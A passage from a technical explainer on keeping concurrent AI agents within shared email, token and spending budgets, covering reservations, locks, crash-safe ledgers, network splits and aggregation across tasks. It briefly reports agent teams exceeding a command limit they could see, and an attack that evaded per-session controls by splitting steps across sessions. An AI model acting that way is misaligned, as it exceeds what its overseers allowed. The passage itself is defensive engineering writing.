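If the request fits, the gateway adds *m* to *P* in the same step, so no other request can come between the check and the change. The first worker's request gives 490 + 0 + 5 = 495, and the gateway reserves 5 emails. The second gives 490 + 5 + 5 = 500, which just fits. The third would bring the total to 505, so the gateway refuses it and the nine after it. The first two workers send their emails, and the job ends with a total of 500.

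Once the emails have gone out, the gateway settles the reservation by removing it from *P* and adding the number actually sent to *S*. If one of the two workers finds that 2 of its 5 customers have closed their accounts, it sends 3 emails and the other 2 become available again. A refusal can therefore be temporary, and the gateway should tell a refused worker whether the unavailable part of the allowance has been spent or only reserved. Reserving one email at a time also helps, because a slow worker then makes only one email unavailable to the others instead of five.

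A lock can make the step indivisible because only one worker can hold it at a time. The software takes the lock, checks the remaining allowance, reserves the worker's share, and releases the lock before the worker sends anything. Holding the lock until the emails had gone out would also be safe, but then only one worker could send at a time.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that uses both a preliminary check and a reservation. The check rejects an action that can't fit within the budget, but it sets nothing aside, so on its own it would let all 12 workers through. The reservation holds the most an action could use until the software knows how much the action actually used.

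If limits apply at several levels, the gateway has to reserve at all of them together. If it takes 5 emails from the job's budget and then finds only 3 left in the company's weekly limit, it has to return the 5. Otherwise, no worker can use them. Zhang's software counts each action against the acting agent and every agent above it, and makes each reservation in a single database transaction, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

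#### The same steps with money

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) applies this method to the cost of model calls. In its example, which uses invented prices, an agent has $0.02 to answer a support ticket. Before each request, the program counts the input tokens and assumes the highest input price and the longest answer it allows:

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.

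The first reply costs $0.01, so the program returns $0.0046 to the budget. A second reply could cost up to $0.0146, but only $0.01 is left, so the program doesn't request it. The second reply would have fit the budget if it had cost the same as the first, but the program can't calculate the price in advance.

If a reply costs more than the program reserved for it, the program records the full cost and blocks further requests. If it can't determine the cost, it abandons the run and keeps the reservation.

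The example's lock works only within one running program. When workers in several programs share a budget, OpenAI advises using a shared store that checks the budget and reserves from it in one operation.

### Khan's test with and without a lock

Khan's experiment with three sub-agents, in which a call cost 23 units and the software allowed for 31, had five arrangements in all. A unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each arrangement had 30 trials:

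| Arrangement | Budget | Trials over budget | Average spent | Calls allowed per trial |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Python, shared count with no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
| Python, shared count with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Rust, separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, separate shares of 33 | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
| Rust, shared count with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

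In the first arrangement, all three sub-agents checked the count while it still showed no spending. Each found room for 31 units and made its call, and together they spent 3 × 23 = 69 units, 15% over the budget. This happened because each sub-agent waited for the model between checking the count and recording its cost, and the Python system running the program switches to another sub-agent whenever one is waiting. A developer could reasonably overlook this and leave out a lock, because the system executes only one piece of code at a time.

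Some of the four zeros are more informative than others. With shares of 20, the software stayed within the budget only by refusing every call. With a budget of 100, even the unlocked count would have stayed within the limit, because three calls use only 69 units. The last arrangement used a much shorter prompt, as Khan concedes, and each call used 1 unit. Three such calls couldn't have exceeded 60 with or without a lock, although the arrangement does show the lock admitting one sub-agent and refusing two. The useful comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in the lock and reservations.

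Khan also tested the unlocked count with budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units. It overspent only at 50 and 60, where three calls together cost more than the budget. A developer who tested the program with a large budget would therefore miss the fault, which would appear only when the budget was nearly used up.

Khan wrote the unlocked program as a minimal reconstruction to show the race. The overrun catalogue suggests that similar faults occur in real projects, but the experiment can't show how often. Because the 30 trials were nearly identical, Khan presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than a statistical finding.

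### What Rust's ownership rules add

The Rust versions are meant to protect against a developer who forgets the lock. They don't keep spending within the budget any better than the locked Python version, because a correct lock already does that.

In the programming language Rust, each value has one owner, and code that passes a value to another part of the program can no longer use it. Khan's software represents a budget as a value that the program cannot copy. When a parent agent splits its budget, two smaller budgets replace the original. Khan tested this with three faulty programs. One tried to give the same budget to two sub-agents, another tried to copy a budget, and the third tried to use a parent's budget after splitting it. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejected all three.

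This helps because the developer learns of the mistake before any agent runs. It matters little with a single agent. In Khan's test, a four-line Python counter did equally well, with no overspending in 30 trials. With several agents, Ye and Tan's contracts also match the Rust version if the developer calls their budget check everywhere it is needed.

The cap still depends on an ordinary subtraction while the program runs, because the Rust compiler doesn't enforce it. Any code with permission to create a budget can create a second one, so someone has to review that code. The rules also apply only within one running program. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue uses Rust as its main language.

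They help most when each agent has its own share. For the shared count, Khan had to write the lock and the reservation by hand in Rust, just as in Python. A later version, which Khan connected to the Rust agent framework Rig, makes each reservation from a shared pool a value that a sub-agent can't copy or spend twice.

The billing company can get similar protection without Rust. If only the mail gateway has the password, and the gateway always reserves before it sends, a developer who writes a new worker can't leave the reservation out.

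### Checking less often

Many products compare past spending with the limit at certain moments and let work continue if any allowance is left, without reserving any of it. These checks are subject to the same race, and the possible overshoot depends on how much work can start between one check and the next.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit for the agents that Anthropic hosts. All threads in a session share one budget, and the platform checks the session's total before each model request. Requests that have already started can finish, so a session with a 50-cent limit might stop at 53 cents. Anthropic says the overshoot is at most one model request per thread. If 12 threads each start a 3-cent request when the total is just under 50 cents, the session can reach almost 86 cents.

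Codex stops each thread a little later, when the thread records the tokens from its latest response. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, calls this "intentionally a soft boundary", because Codex sends no signal to interrupt the other threads. Vaughan's figure of 20,000 extra tokens for ten threads assumes a 2,000-token response from each. But Codex also counts the context the model reads, by default at a tenth of its length. If each thread's last request included 50,000 tokens of context, the ten threads would add another 50,000 tokens to the count.

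Vaughan suggests allowing for this when setting the limit. For a job that should need 500,000 tokens, with ten threads and 3,000 tokens per response, Vaughan adds 10 × 3,000 to get 530,000, before a further margin. The higher limit makes the budget less likely to stop a normal job early. Someone who must not exceed 500,000 tokens has to subtract the 30,000 instead, for a limit of 470,000, and should base the calculation on the longest possible response, since an average can't guarantee that the total stays under 500,000.

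#### Does Docker overshoot by only one turn?

Docker checks its budgets between turns, so when agents run in parallel, several turns can be in progress when the budget runs out. Docker tells users that a run can overshoot "by at most the turn already in flight", which is right when one agent works at a time, as when an orchestrator hands over a task and waits for the result. But Docker's *Background Agents Tool* describes sub-agents that run in parallel while the orchestrator keeps working, and a single command can wait for up to 100 of them.

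Docker's documentation doesn't suggest that the software cuts short turns already in progress when the budget runs out, and for the time limit it says that a model call or tool that has started will finish. The safer reading is therefore that spending can exceed the limit by up to one turn for each active agent. With a limit of $0.50 and turns that cost $0.05, one agent could take the total to just under $0.55, while ten could take it to just under $1.00. A user could test this by starting ten background agents with a very small budget and comparing the final cost with that of a single agent.

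Turns are an even worse unit for emails. If 12 workers each began a turn when the count was 499, and each emailed 40 customers during that turn, the job would end with 979 emails sent.

#### Checking only before an agent starts

car_multi's *budget.rs*, part of a Rust library for coordinating agents, checks the budget only before it starts an agent. When agents run one after another, the overshoot is at most one agent's use. When they start as a batch, all the checks happen before any agent has reported its use, so the whole batch can start. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, 12 agents that use 50,000 each would use 600,000. The true figure could be higher still, because the library doesn't count tokens used by agents that fail.

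car_multi's developers did this on purpose, and they left a comment in the code warning others not to add a lock. A lock alone wouldn't help, because the first agent would still have used no tokens when the second one checked. The library would have to reserve the most tokens each agent could use over its whole life, which it could do if each agent had an enforced cap. With caps of 50,000 tokens, it would reserve 100,000 for the first two agents and refuse the other ten.

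The same library enforces an exact limit on the number of agents. It reads the current count and raises it only if the count still has that value. Otherwise, it reads the count again and retries. In one of the library's tests, 16 threads each try 100 times to start an agent under a limit of 50, and exactly 50 attempts succeed. Counting agents is easier than counting tokens because each agent adds exactly one to the count.

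A product's description may not make clear which method it uses. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports that a one-cent limit at the company Orbyt Labs stopped runs only after their estimated cost had reached about $0.48 and $0.40. The company's written procedure called the limit a reservation, but its records showed that the software stopped each run after it had crossed the limit. These figures are estimates, not invoices, and few people would set a one-cent limit for real work. But the overshoot, about 40 times the limit, depends on how much an agent does between checks, not on the size of the budget.

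### The price of reserving too much

Reservations keep agents within the budget only if they cover everything a call ends up using, so the software has to reserve the most the call could use. Other agents can't use any excess until the call finishes.

Khan's default method estimates the number of input tokens from the length of the text in bytes, adds a safety margin where the provider needs one, and assumes the longest permitted answer. It typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. By Khan's estimate, 1,000 sessions a day that cost $0.50 each would need reservations of $3,000 to cover $500 of use. Khan compared three methods:

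| Method | Amount reserved, as a multiple of actual cost | Added delay per call |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Text length with a fixed margin | 6.2 on average, median 2.5 | Negligible |
| Text length with an adaptive margin | Median 2.1 | Negligible |
| Exact token count, through an extra request | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The gap between the average and the median in the first row shows that some calls have far larger reservations than most. Estimating reservations is even harder for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their providers charge for reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer, and Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost. For these models, Khan recommends first using the provider's cap on reasoning.

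Large reservations reduce how many agents can work at once. If a call costs 1 cent and the software reserves 6, a budget of $1 allows 16 calls at a time instead of 100. More calls can start as others settle, so the agents can still spend most of the budget, but the job takes longer.

If the software reserves more than each task costs, the last part of the budget may never be usable. In Khan's test with Rig, a single agent had $0.05 for 40 tasks. It completed 22, and the software refused the other 18 with $0.0096 left. At the average cost of about $0.0018 per task, that would have paid for about five more. But the software was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104 for a typical task, which was slightly more than the amount left.

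Settlement can also return too much money to the budget. The software usually takes the cost from the provider's usage report, so if the report is too low, the software puts back money the agents have already spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of error. With accurate reports, no session went over budget. When the reports showed half the true use, 666 sessions went over, and when they showed a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138%. In a repeat of the last case, correcting the count against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to about 23%.

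### Why emails and payments need exact limits

A company can often tolerate overshooting a token budget, because it can set the limit lower to allow for the extra cost. Extra emails, however, go to people outside the company, and Zhang notes that a failure in the accounting can't undo an action that has already happened. If a 500-email job overshoots by 4%, 20 more people get an email, and correcting the count afterwards doesn't change that.

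If each customer should get only one apology or one refund, two workers that check the limit at the same moment can each issue one, and the customer gets two. Setting the limit lower to leave headroom can't solve this, because the only lower limit is zero, which would block the action.

A payment card's spending limit isn't necessarily exact. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says that a card's running total can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds. If 12 agents shared a card with a $300 monthly limit and each spent $100 within those 30 seconds, they might spend $1,200 before the total caught up. Tips and fees that arrive later can also push spending over the limit. Lithic's *Spend Limits* says that cardholders may exceed a limit in rare cases because the total takes time to update.

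A company that gives agents a card can keep its own running total and reserve the amount of each purchase, plus an allowance for tips and fees, before the agent pays. The card's limit then serves as a backstop. Stripe also lets the company cap the amount of each purchase, and this cap doesn't depend on an up-to-date total.

Exact limits are also easier to enforce for emails and refunds than for tokens. The number of recipients or the refund amount is known beforehand, so the gateway can reserve exactly what the action will use and hold the reservation only until the action finishes.

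## Keeping the total correct through crashes, lost replies and network splits

Reserving emails before sending them keeps the job within its budget of 500 as long as the software has a correct record of what happened to each reservation. Suppose the job has sent 460 emails, and worker 3 reserves the last 40. It sends them, but the network loses its confirmation to the controller, the program that keeps the job's count. After a minute with no message from worker 3, the controller treats it as crashed and makes its 40 reserved emails available again. Worker 9 then reserves and sends 40 emails. The controller's count is now 500, but the job has sent 540.

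### Why a longer timeout doesn't help

A longer wait makes this mistake rarer, but no waiting time rules it out. After a minute or even an hour without confirmation, worker 3 may have crashed before sending anything, or it may have sent everything and the confirmation is late or lost. The controller has received nothing in either case, so it can't determine whether returning the allowance is safe.

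The emails themselves can also be late. Worker 3's batch might wait in a queue until after the controller's timeout expires and worker 9 has sent its own batch. Checking the log of sent mail before returning the allowance would not prevent the overrun, because worker 3's emails would not be in the log yet.

Two common remedies don't solve this problem. Many services accept an idempotency key, a reference number that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so that the service acts on the request only once. If worker 3 repeats its batch under the same key, no customer gets a second copy. But worker 9's batch is a different one, with its own key. Zhu and Wang explain that a key stops one action from happening twice but doesn't stop two actions from using the same allowance. The other remedy is compensation, a later action meant to make up for an earlier one, such as refunding a duplicate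 purchase. Compensation can't unsend an email, and even where it is possible, it can fail or cost money.

### Following one batch through the protocol

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that counts an allowance against the budget until there is proof of what happened to it. Trusted software runs the gateway described earlier and a ledger that records who holds each part of the budget.

The budget starts as 500 units, each with exactly one holder at a time. When the orchestrator gives worker 3 some units, the ledger moves them in a single step. If the two have separate databases, a single step isn't possible, so the units are "in transit" and neither side can spend them. A single record determines whether the recipient has accepted the transfer or the sender has cancelled it. The record can't change once set, so the two sides can't both end up with the units. If a message about the transfer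 gets lost, the sender repeats it under the same transfer number so that the recipient can't collect the units twice.

To send its 40 emails, worker 3 proposes the batch, and the trusted software takes these steps:

1. The ledger marks 40 units as reserved and saves the details of the batch in the same database transaction.
2. The ledger moves the units from reserved to quarantined, which means that the emails may have gone out, and saves a signed permit for the batch.
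3. The software passes the batch to the gateway. The gateway checks the permit, records that it has accepted the batch, and sends the emails. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the recorded result and sends nothing.
4. The ledger settles the units when it has signed evidence of the outcome.

The order matters because the software can crash between any two steps:

| When the crash happens | State of the 40 units | What the software does after restarting |
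| :- | :- | :- |
| Before it saves step 1 | Available | Nothing, because the batch has no reservation |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Reserved | Returns the units, because the batch can't have left |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | Quarantined | Asks the gateway about the batch |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | Quarantined | Asks the gateway about the batch |

After a crash between steps 2 and 3, the units are unavailable even though no email has gone out. Zhu and Wang accept this because recording the batch only after sending it would be worse. A crash between sending and recording would then leave the sent emails out of the ledger.

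When the software asks about a batch, the gateway may return a signed receipt showing how much the action used. The ledger counts that amount as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an action reserves $10 and 3 calls but uses $7.30 and 1 call, so $2.70 and 2 calls go back. A second copy of the receipt changes nothing, and the ledger rejects a receipt for the same action with different figures.

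The gateway may instead certify that it never accepted the batch and never will, in which case all 40 units become available. If it gives neither answer, the units stay in quarantine. An administrator can write them off, but nobody can return them to the pool just because time has passed or the worker claims to have sent nothing.

#### Shutting out old workers

To guarantee that it will never accept a batch, the gateway must be able to block the worker that might still send it. Each allowance therefore has a generation number. If worker 3 appears to be lost, the controller raises the number from 1 to 2, and the gateway rejects any new request from generation 1. Programmers call this barrier a fence. If worker 3 had only stalled and tries to send its batch an hour later, the gateway rejects it.

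The gateway can still send a batch it accepted before the fencing number was raised, so raising the number doesn't release that batch's 40 units. A replacement worker can have only the units that worker 3 never committed to an action, plus any that a receipt or certificate has released. The gateway also has to enforce the new number itself. If the number were only in the controller's database, a stalled worker with the mail password could resume and send its emails anyway.

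In the opening example, the ledger would show 460 emails spent and 40 in quarantine, so it would refuse worker 9's request. Once the software obtained the receipt for worker 3's batch, the ledger would show 500 spent, matching the number of emails sent.

### The ledger equation

At every moment, including just after a crash, the ledger must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

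Partway through the billing job, the amounts might be:

| Term | Meaning | Emails |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Available | An agent can use them now | 60 |
| In transit | They are moving between two databases, and neither side can use them | 20 |
| Reserved | The ledger has set them aside for a batch that can't have left yet | 15 |
| Quarantined | The batch may have gone out, but there is no proof yet | 40 |
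| Committed | A signed receipt shows that the emails went out | 365 |
| Forfeited | An administrator has written them off because nobody could establish the outcome | 0 |
| Issued | The whole budget | 500 |

Checking only that no more than 500 emails have gone out would also pass here, but it wouldn't show how much of the budget is stuck. With 365 emails confirmed, the job seems to have 135 left, but agents can send only 60 of them now. Zhu and Wang recommend showing the quarantined amount next to the remaining balance. If the budget covers several resources, the equation holds for each resource separately.

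The ledger could balance even if an agent sent uncounted emails through another route, so the protocol also requires every real action to match exactly one entry that is quarantined, committed or forfeited. The amount the settled actions used plus the most the uncertain ones could use then can't exceed the budget.

### When two branches rejoin

If workers 3 and 8 both pass work to a reviewer and both refer to the same allowance of 10 emails, the reviewer has only 10, like the specialist in the earlier example. The reviewer's software miscounts if it adds the balances the two workers report and gets 20.

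The balances alone can't reveal the mistake, because two separate allowances of 10 would produce the same reports. Zhu and Wang solve this by treating an allowance as a set of individual units. If both workers report units 461 to 470, combining their reports gives 10 units. If worker 8 instead has units 471 to 480, the reviewer gets 20. The ledger can store these units as ranges instead of listing each one.

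Before combining two allowances, the ledger checks that they don't overlap, that they come from the same root budget and that no action is pending on their units. It also checks that both are current, because a worker might still have a copy of the certificate for an allowance it has already returned. The ledger then closes the old allowances and creates the combined one in a single transaction.

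The reviewer can often work without a combined allowance. It can keep two separate allowances and charge each email to one of them, or it can read both workers' findings without receiving any of their budget. A branch that still has a batch in quarantine can pass on only its unaffected units.

### When the network splits

Suppose the company has mail gateways at an eastern and a western site, which normally share one count. The connection between them fails when the job is allowed only one more email. The company wants both sites to keep working and the total to stay within 500, but Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can guarantee both while the last email is assigned to neither site.

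If only the eastern site receives a request, and it must keep working without contacting the west, it has to approve the email. The same is true of the western site when it alone receives a request. If both receive one, each has exactly the information it would have if the other were idle, so each approves, and two emails go out on an allowance of one. This can happen even without crashes or faulty storage. Making the decisions random doesn't guarantee the limit either, because if each site sometimes approves, both sometimes will.

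The solution is to assign each unit to one site beforehand, an arrangement called escrow that Zhu and Wang take from database research. If 60 emails are left and each of two sites holds 30, both can keep sending during a network split without exceeding 60 in total. As with any fixed allocation, one site can run out while the other has emails to spare, and here it can't borrow them until the connection returns. Zhu and Wang suggest sizing shares by expected demand, keeping a small reserve at each site and moving allowance between sites before a planned disconnection.

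A company with one mail gateway doesn't need escrow. A worker that can't reach the gateway can't send anything, so a separate share would be no use to it. Escrow is necessary when several gateways approve emails independently, or when one gateway has to keep working without access to the ledger.

#### A visible count is not enough

Even with a working network, agents can overspend a budget that no system enforces. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, argues that a limit shared by several agents needs either one system that enforces the total or quotas that divide it. Heng tested this on a task in which a planner, an executor and a verifier could together run at most 20 commands:

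| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
| :- | :- |
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the running count | 4 of 5 |
| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |

Five runs of one task show that agents can exceed a limit even when they can see the current count, so a gateway that can refuse actions is still needed when every worker has an accurate balance. The runs are weak evidence of how often other teams would overspend. Heng found no drop in average progress on the task when the software enforced the limit.

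### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang prove their results on paper for any number of units and agents, under nine assumptions about the surrounding software. They also used model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of events in a small version of the system, and ran a prototype that they repeatedly crashed:

| Test | Scope | Violations |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model of reservations, settlement and generation changes | 2 units and 2 actors, giving 16,592 distinct states | None |
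| Model of splitting and rejoining | 2 resources, 4 units and 4 allowances, giving 21 distinct states | None |
| Prototype with two services and separate databases | 10 scenarios, with 9 forced shutdowns | None |

The prototype's scenarios included shutdowns just before and just after each important save, a lost reply, and an action that the gateway accepted before a fence but finished after it. A separate program checked the saved records against the rules.

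They also broke the rules to see whether the tests would detect it. When they let a timeout return an allowance, both the model checker and the prototype's checker caught the fault. When they let branches rejoin using old certificates without a check for overlap, 4 units became 8. The second test removed two safeguards at once, so it doesn't show what happens if only one is missing.

The evidence is strongest for lost replies and crashes, which both the models and the prototype covered. The prototype didn't transfer allowances between branch databases or rejoin branches, so the evidence for those parts comes from the proofs and the small models. None of the tests involved language models or a real outside service, and the prototype ran on one machine. Zhu and Wang are affiliated with a company that develops technology for governing agents, and they haven't released the test code.

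### The price of certainty

The protocol leaves some allowance unused rather than risk an overrun. How much stays unused depends on the evidence the receiving service can provide. If the company can look up a batch by its key, a lost reply usually delays settlement only until the next query. If the service issues receipts but can't look up old requests, a lost receipt may tie up the allowance permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger's internal sums can still be correct, but there is no guarantee that they match the number of emails sent.

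Smaller batches limit how much one lost reply can leave in quarantine, but they don't reduce the average total. If 1% of replies are permanently lost, sending 500 emails one at a time would leave about 5 in quarantine. Sending them in 50 batches of 10 would lose half a reply on average, which is also 5 emails. The total varies more with larger batches.

A faulty sub-agent can also tie up its share of the budget by starting actions whose outcome nobody can determine. Zhu and Wang therefore recommend capping how much one sub-agent can reserve.

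The guarantee doesn't cover emails that bypass the gateway, including any sent by a tool that another tool calls internally. It also requires a way to find out what happened to an email after the gateway passed it on. If the gateway uses an outside mail provider and the provider's reply gets lost, the gateway has no record of whether the email was sent, which was the controller's problem in the opening example. The company can't fix this with its own software unless the provider cooperates, so it should check whether the provider recognises repeated requests and can look up a message by the company's own reference number. If not, the company should count every email that gets no reply from the provider as sent.

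Zhu and Wang suggest introducing the protocol in stages. A company would first give each action a permanent reference number, then store its counts in a durable database and reserve allowance before acting. Next, the company would add gateways for high-impact actions, then exclusive shares for sub-agents, and finally fences and checks on rejoining branches. The billing job has one gateway and no rejoining branches, so the company can leave out much of the protocol, but it still shouldn't return an allowance just because a reply is late.

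### Rate limits across several sites

Network engineers faced a similar problem with internet traffic, though they could accept an approximate answer. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a provider with ten sites that wants to limit a customer to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If every site allows 100 Mbps, the total can reach 1,000 Mbps. If every site allows 10 Mbps, a customer whose traffic all goes to one site gets only a tenth of what it paid for.

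In their system, a program called a limiter at each site measures the local traffic. Several times a second, it sends updates to a few other limiters chosen at random, which pass the information on. Each limiter can then estimate the overall demand without a central counter. Raghavan and colleagues compared three ways of using those estimates:

- **Global token bucket.** A token bucket fills with permits at the permitted rate, and each packet of data uses some up. Every site has a bucket that fills at the full global rate, but its limiter also removes permits for the estimated traffic elsewhere.
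- **Global random drop.** Each limiter discards packets at random with probability (demand − limit) / demand. If demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10, it discards 20% of them.
- **Flow proportional share.** Each limiter gets a share of the limit based on how many connections could use more bandwidth. If one site has 7 such connections and another has 3, they get 7 and 3 Mbps of a 10 Mbps limit. A connection that is slow for some other reason counts as only a fraction of one.

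The global token bucket kept the total near 10 Mbps in a test with two sites, but the site with 7 connections took almost all of it. The other two methods divided the traffic more fairly. In two further tests, their average totals were close to those of a single central limiter:

| Test, with two sites | Limit | Central limiter | Random drop | Proportional share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 connections with different delays | 10 Mbps | 10.57 | 10.63 | 10.43 |
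| 5,000 connections | 50 Mbps | 51 | 53 | 46 |

Random drop failed to keep total traffic to the limit once there were more than 50 limiters, because it depends on very recent estimates. Proportional share still kept traffic near 50 Mbps with 490 limiters, and the limiters' messages to each other used bandwidth equal to less than 3% of the limit.

In *Distributed Rate Limiter* (2026), Torre, Chang and Wang describe rebuilding the system at Stanford and repeating the test with two sites and a 10 Mbps limit. Proportional share again stayed close to 10 Mbps. Random drop was harder to reproduce. Even after they made the limiters discard packets earlier and more aggressively, its total peaked near 20 Mbps and later settled at about 10.4. They blame out-of-date estimates, because traffic may already be above 10 Mbps by the time a limiter calculates that it has reached that level.

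#### Partial failures

If all the limiters lose contact and each assumes that the others have no traffic, *N* sites can together use *N* times the limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that a limiter should give up 1/*N* of the global limit for each site it can't reach. A completely isolated site is then left with 1/*N*, much like an escrow share.

Webb, Vattikonda and colleagues (2013) found a gap in this rule when they deployed the system on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network (*Scalable Coordination of a Tightly-Coupled Service in the Wide Area*). Suppose there are three limiters, A, B and C. If C loses contact with both others, A and B share two-thirds of the limit and C gets one-third, so the total stays within the limit. But if only the link between A and B fails, A and B each end up in a separate group with C. If C has no traffic, A and B can each use two-thirds of the limit,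 for a total of four-thirds.

Such partial failures were common. Over six days, almost all of 182 machines lost contact with a majority of the others at least once for a minute or more, though none was cut off from all of them. Webb and colleagues added servers that assign each limiter to exactly one group and relay messages around broken links. When the servers can't agree on the groups, the affected limiters fall back to fixed equal shares.

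#### Why emails need an exact total

An approximate limit works for traffic because its errors are temporary. If the sites carry 11 Mbps for one second, they can carry 9 Mbps the next, and the average is still 10. TCP, the usual internet protocol for reliable delivery, also slows down and resends when a limiter discards a packet, so the user normally notices only a delay.

If a job exceeds its email budget, it can't make up for the excess by sending fewer emails later. Suppose ten gateways each send one email a second and exchange their counts every 30 seconds. If the job reaches 500 just after an exchange, they can send almost 300 more before the next one. More frequent exchanges would reduce the excess, but a company that needs a firm limit of 500 has to use a single authoritative count or exclusive shares. It can still use an approximate limiter to control how fast the emails go out.

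## Adding up separate tasks run for the same person or organisation

Suppose three employees learn of the billing error on the same morning and each starts the email job. The jobs look slow, so each employee starts three more copies. Every copy is a new task with its own budget of 500 emails, so the twelve tasks together may send 6,000. If each task emails all 450 customers, it stays 50 emails under its budget, but every customer gets twelve apologies, for a total of 5,400 emails.

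The gateway can allow this even if it keeps all twelve counts correctly, because each new task brings a new budget. The company's weekly limit of 800 emails would stop the copies much sooner, provided the software counts the emails from all twelve towards it. Someone therefore has to decide which tasks belong together.

### Systems that count within one task

Docker's budget resets with each session. The limits in FactGate, the database gateway, cover a single approved task on one fixed copy of the data. A second approved task starts with an empty record and full limits, so if the limit is 6 values, two tasks can release 12. Wu leaves whoever approves the tasks to manage the total over several days.

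*Bounded Agents* lists work spread over several sessions among its limitations. In its tests, the software blocked 23 of 24 attack variants, and the one it let through split its steps across sessions. That test concerned a forbidden combination of actions, but the design also sets its budgets when a session starts. Tracking actions across sessions would require a record that outlasts them, which the paper leaves to future work.

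These boundaries make sense for software that controls one run. A session has a clear start and end, but connecting two tasks requires knowledge about the company that the software may not have.

### Choosing which tasks to add together

The company can group tasks by principal, purpose, recipient or period:

| Tasks counted together | What the rule catches | What it misses | What it wrongly merges |
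| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Same principal | All twelve copies, whichever employee starts them | A copy that the software records under another principal | Apologies and delivery notices |
| Same purpose | Copies with the same purpose label | A copy with a different label for the same work | Two unrelated billing errors |
| Same recipient | A second apology to one customer | Emails to thousands of people who weren't affected | An apology and a delivery notice to one customer |
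| Same period | Copies that run close together | A copy that starts after the period ends | Everything else that runs in the period |

The effect of grouping tasks by principal depends on who counts as a principal. If the software treats each employee as a principal with a weekly limit of 800 emails, the three employees can send 2,400 in total. If it treats the company as the principal, they share a single limit of 800 with everyone else in the company.

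Adding up tasks by purpose matches the harm more closely, but agents and employees may describe the same job differently. One copy might be labelled "apologise for overcharge" and another "notify customers of refund". A person should therefore give the billing error a case number when the company first discovers it, and every task that works on the error should carry that number. The budget of 500 then covers the whole case, so starting another copy does not increase it.

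A case budget alone would not be enough. If all twelve copies work down the same list at the same speed, they use up the 500 emails on about 42 customers, who get about twelve each, and the other 408 get none. The gateway also needs a count for each customer, allowing one apology per case. With both counts, all 450 customers get one email each, and the twelve copies waste only some computing time. Counting by case as well as by customer also prevents separate errors from being treated as one, so a customer affected by two errors can receive two apologies.

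If the weekly limit of 800 emails restarts every Monday, agents can send 800 on Sunday and another 800 on Monday. A rolling limit prevents this by always counting the emails sent in the past seven days. However, employees find it harder to predict when they can send again, because the allowance returns gradually as old emails drop out of the count. The case budget doesn't need a period, because it can last until someone closes the case.

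### How US banks add up cash transactions

US banks must report large cash transactions to the government. Under the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank must count multiple cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000, in or out, during one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

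In *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, applies this to a case much like that of the three employees. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other's transaction, but the company knows about both, so it must add them up and report $14,000. The total is the same whether the customer sends the money to one recipient or two, because the rule here applies to cash the company receives. Recipients do matter when the rule is applied to cash paid out.

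Like the two agents, each copy of the billing job has only its own count. The mail gateway can add up the emails from all the copies, as the money-transfer company can with transfers, but only if the labels on the emails show that the tasks belong together. A bank has to add up the transactions it knows are connected, so its total can miss others that it has no way to connect. A company can get a more complete total for its own agents by refusing emails without a case number.

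In addition to the counting rule, the eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* bans splitting transactions to avoid the report. The definition of structuring in the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1010.100(xx)* covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, so it isn't limited to one-day totals. But it applies only to someone who acts to evade the reporting rules, so two ordinary deposits of $6,000 on different days don't break the ban.

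The gateway adds up the emails sent across tasks, but the total doesn't show why an employee started a new task. The company therefore also needs a rule that staff may not start a new task to renew a used-up budget. An employee who needs to send more emails asks for a higher limit.

The cash rule is a weaker precedent for a limit that stops activity, because passing $10,000 requires a report but the transaction can still go ahead. In the terms used earlier, the rule is an alert.

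### Scheduled agents and tasks for several principals

An agent that runs on a schedule has no user present whose budget its actions could count against. Suppose such an agent checks for failed payments every hour and may email 50 customers each time. Every run is a new task, so the agent can send 24 × 50 = 1,200 emails a day, or 8,400 a week, without exceeding the budget for any single task.

When a task runs on a schedule, one budget should cover all its runs. If an hourly task is allowed 200 emails a day, its 24 runs share that limit. They still share it when a system comes back after six hours offline and starts six missed runs at once.

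The company also has to decide which wider limit these emails count towards. It is better to use the limit of the team that needs the work done, because the employee who created the schedule may change jobs, and counting by agent gives every new scheduled agent its own allowance. The company should also name one employee who is responsible for the work, and the software should copy the team and that employee's name into every run. If that employee leaves, the schedule should pause until someone takes over, and the count should continue under the new owner.

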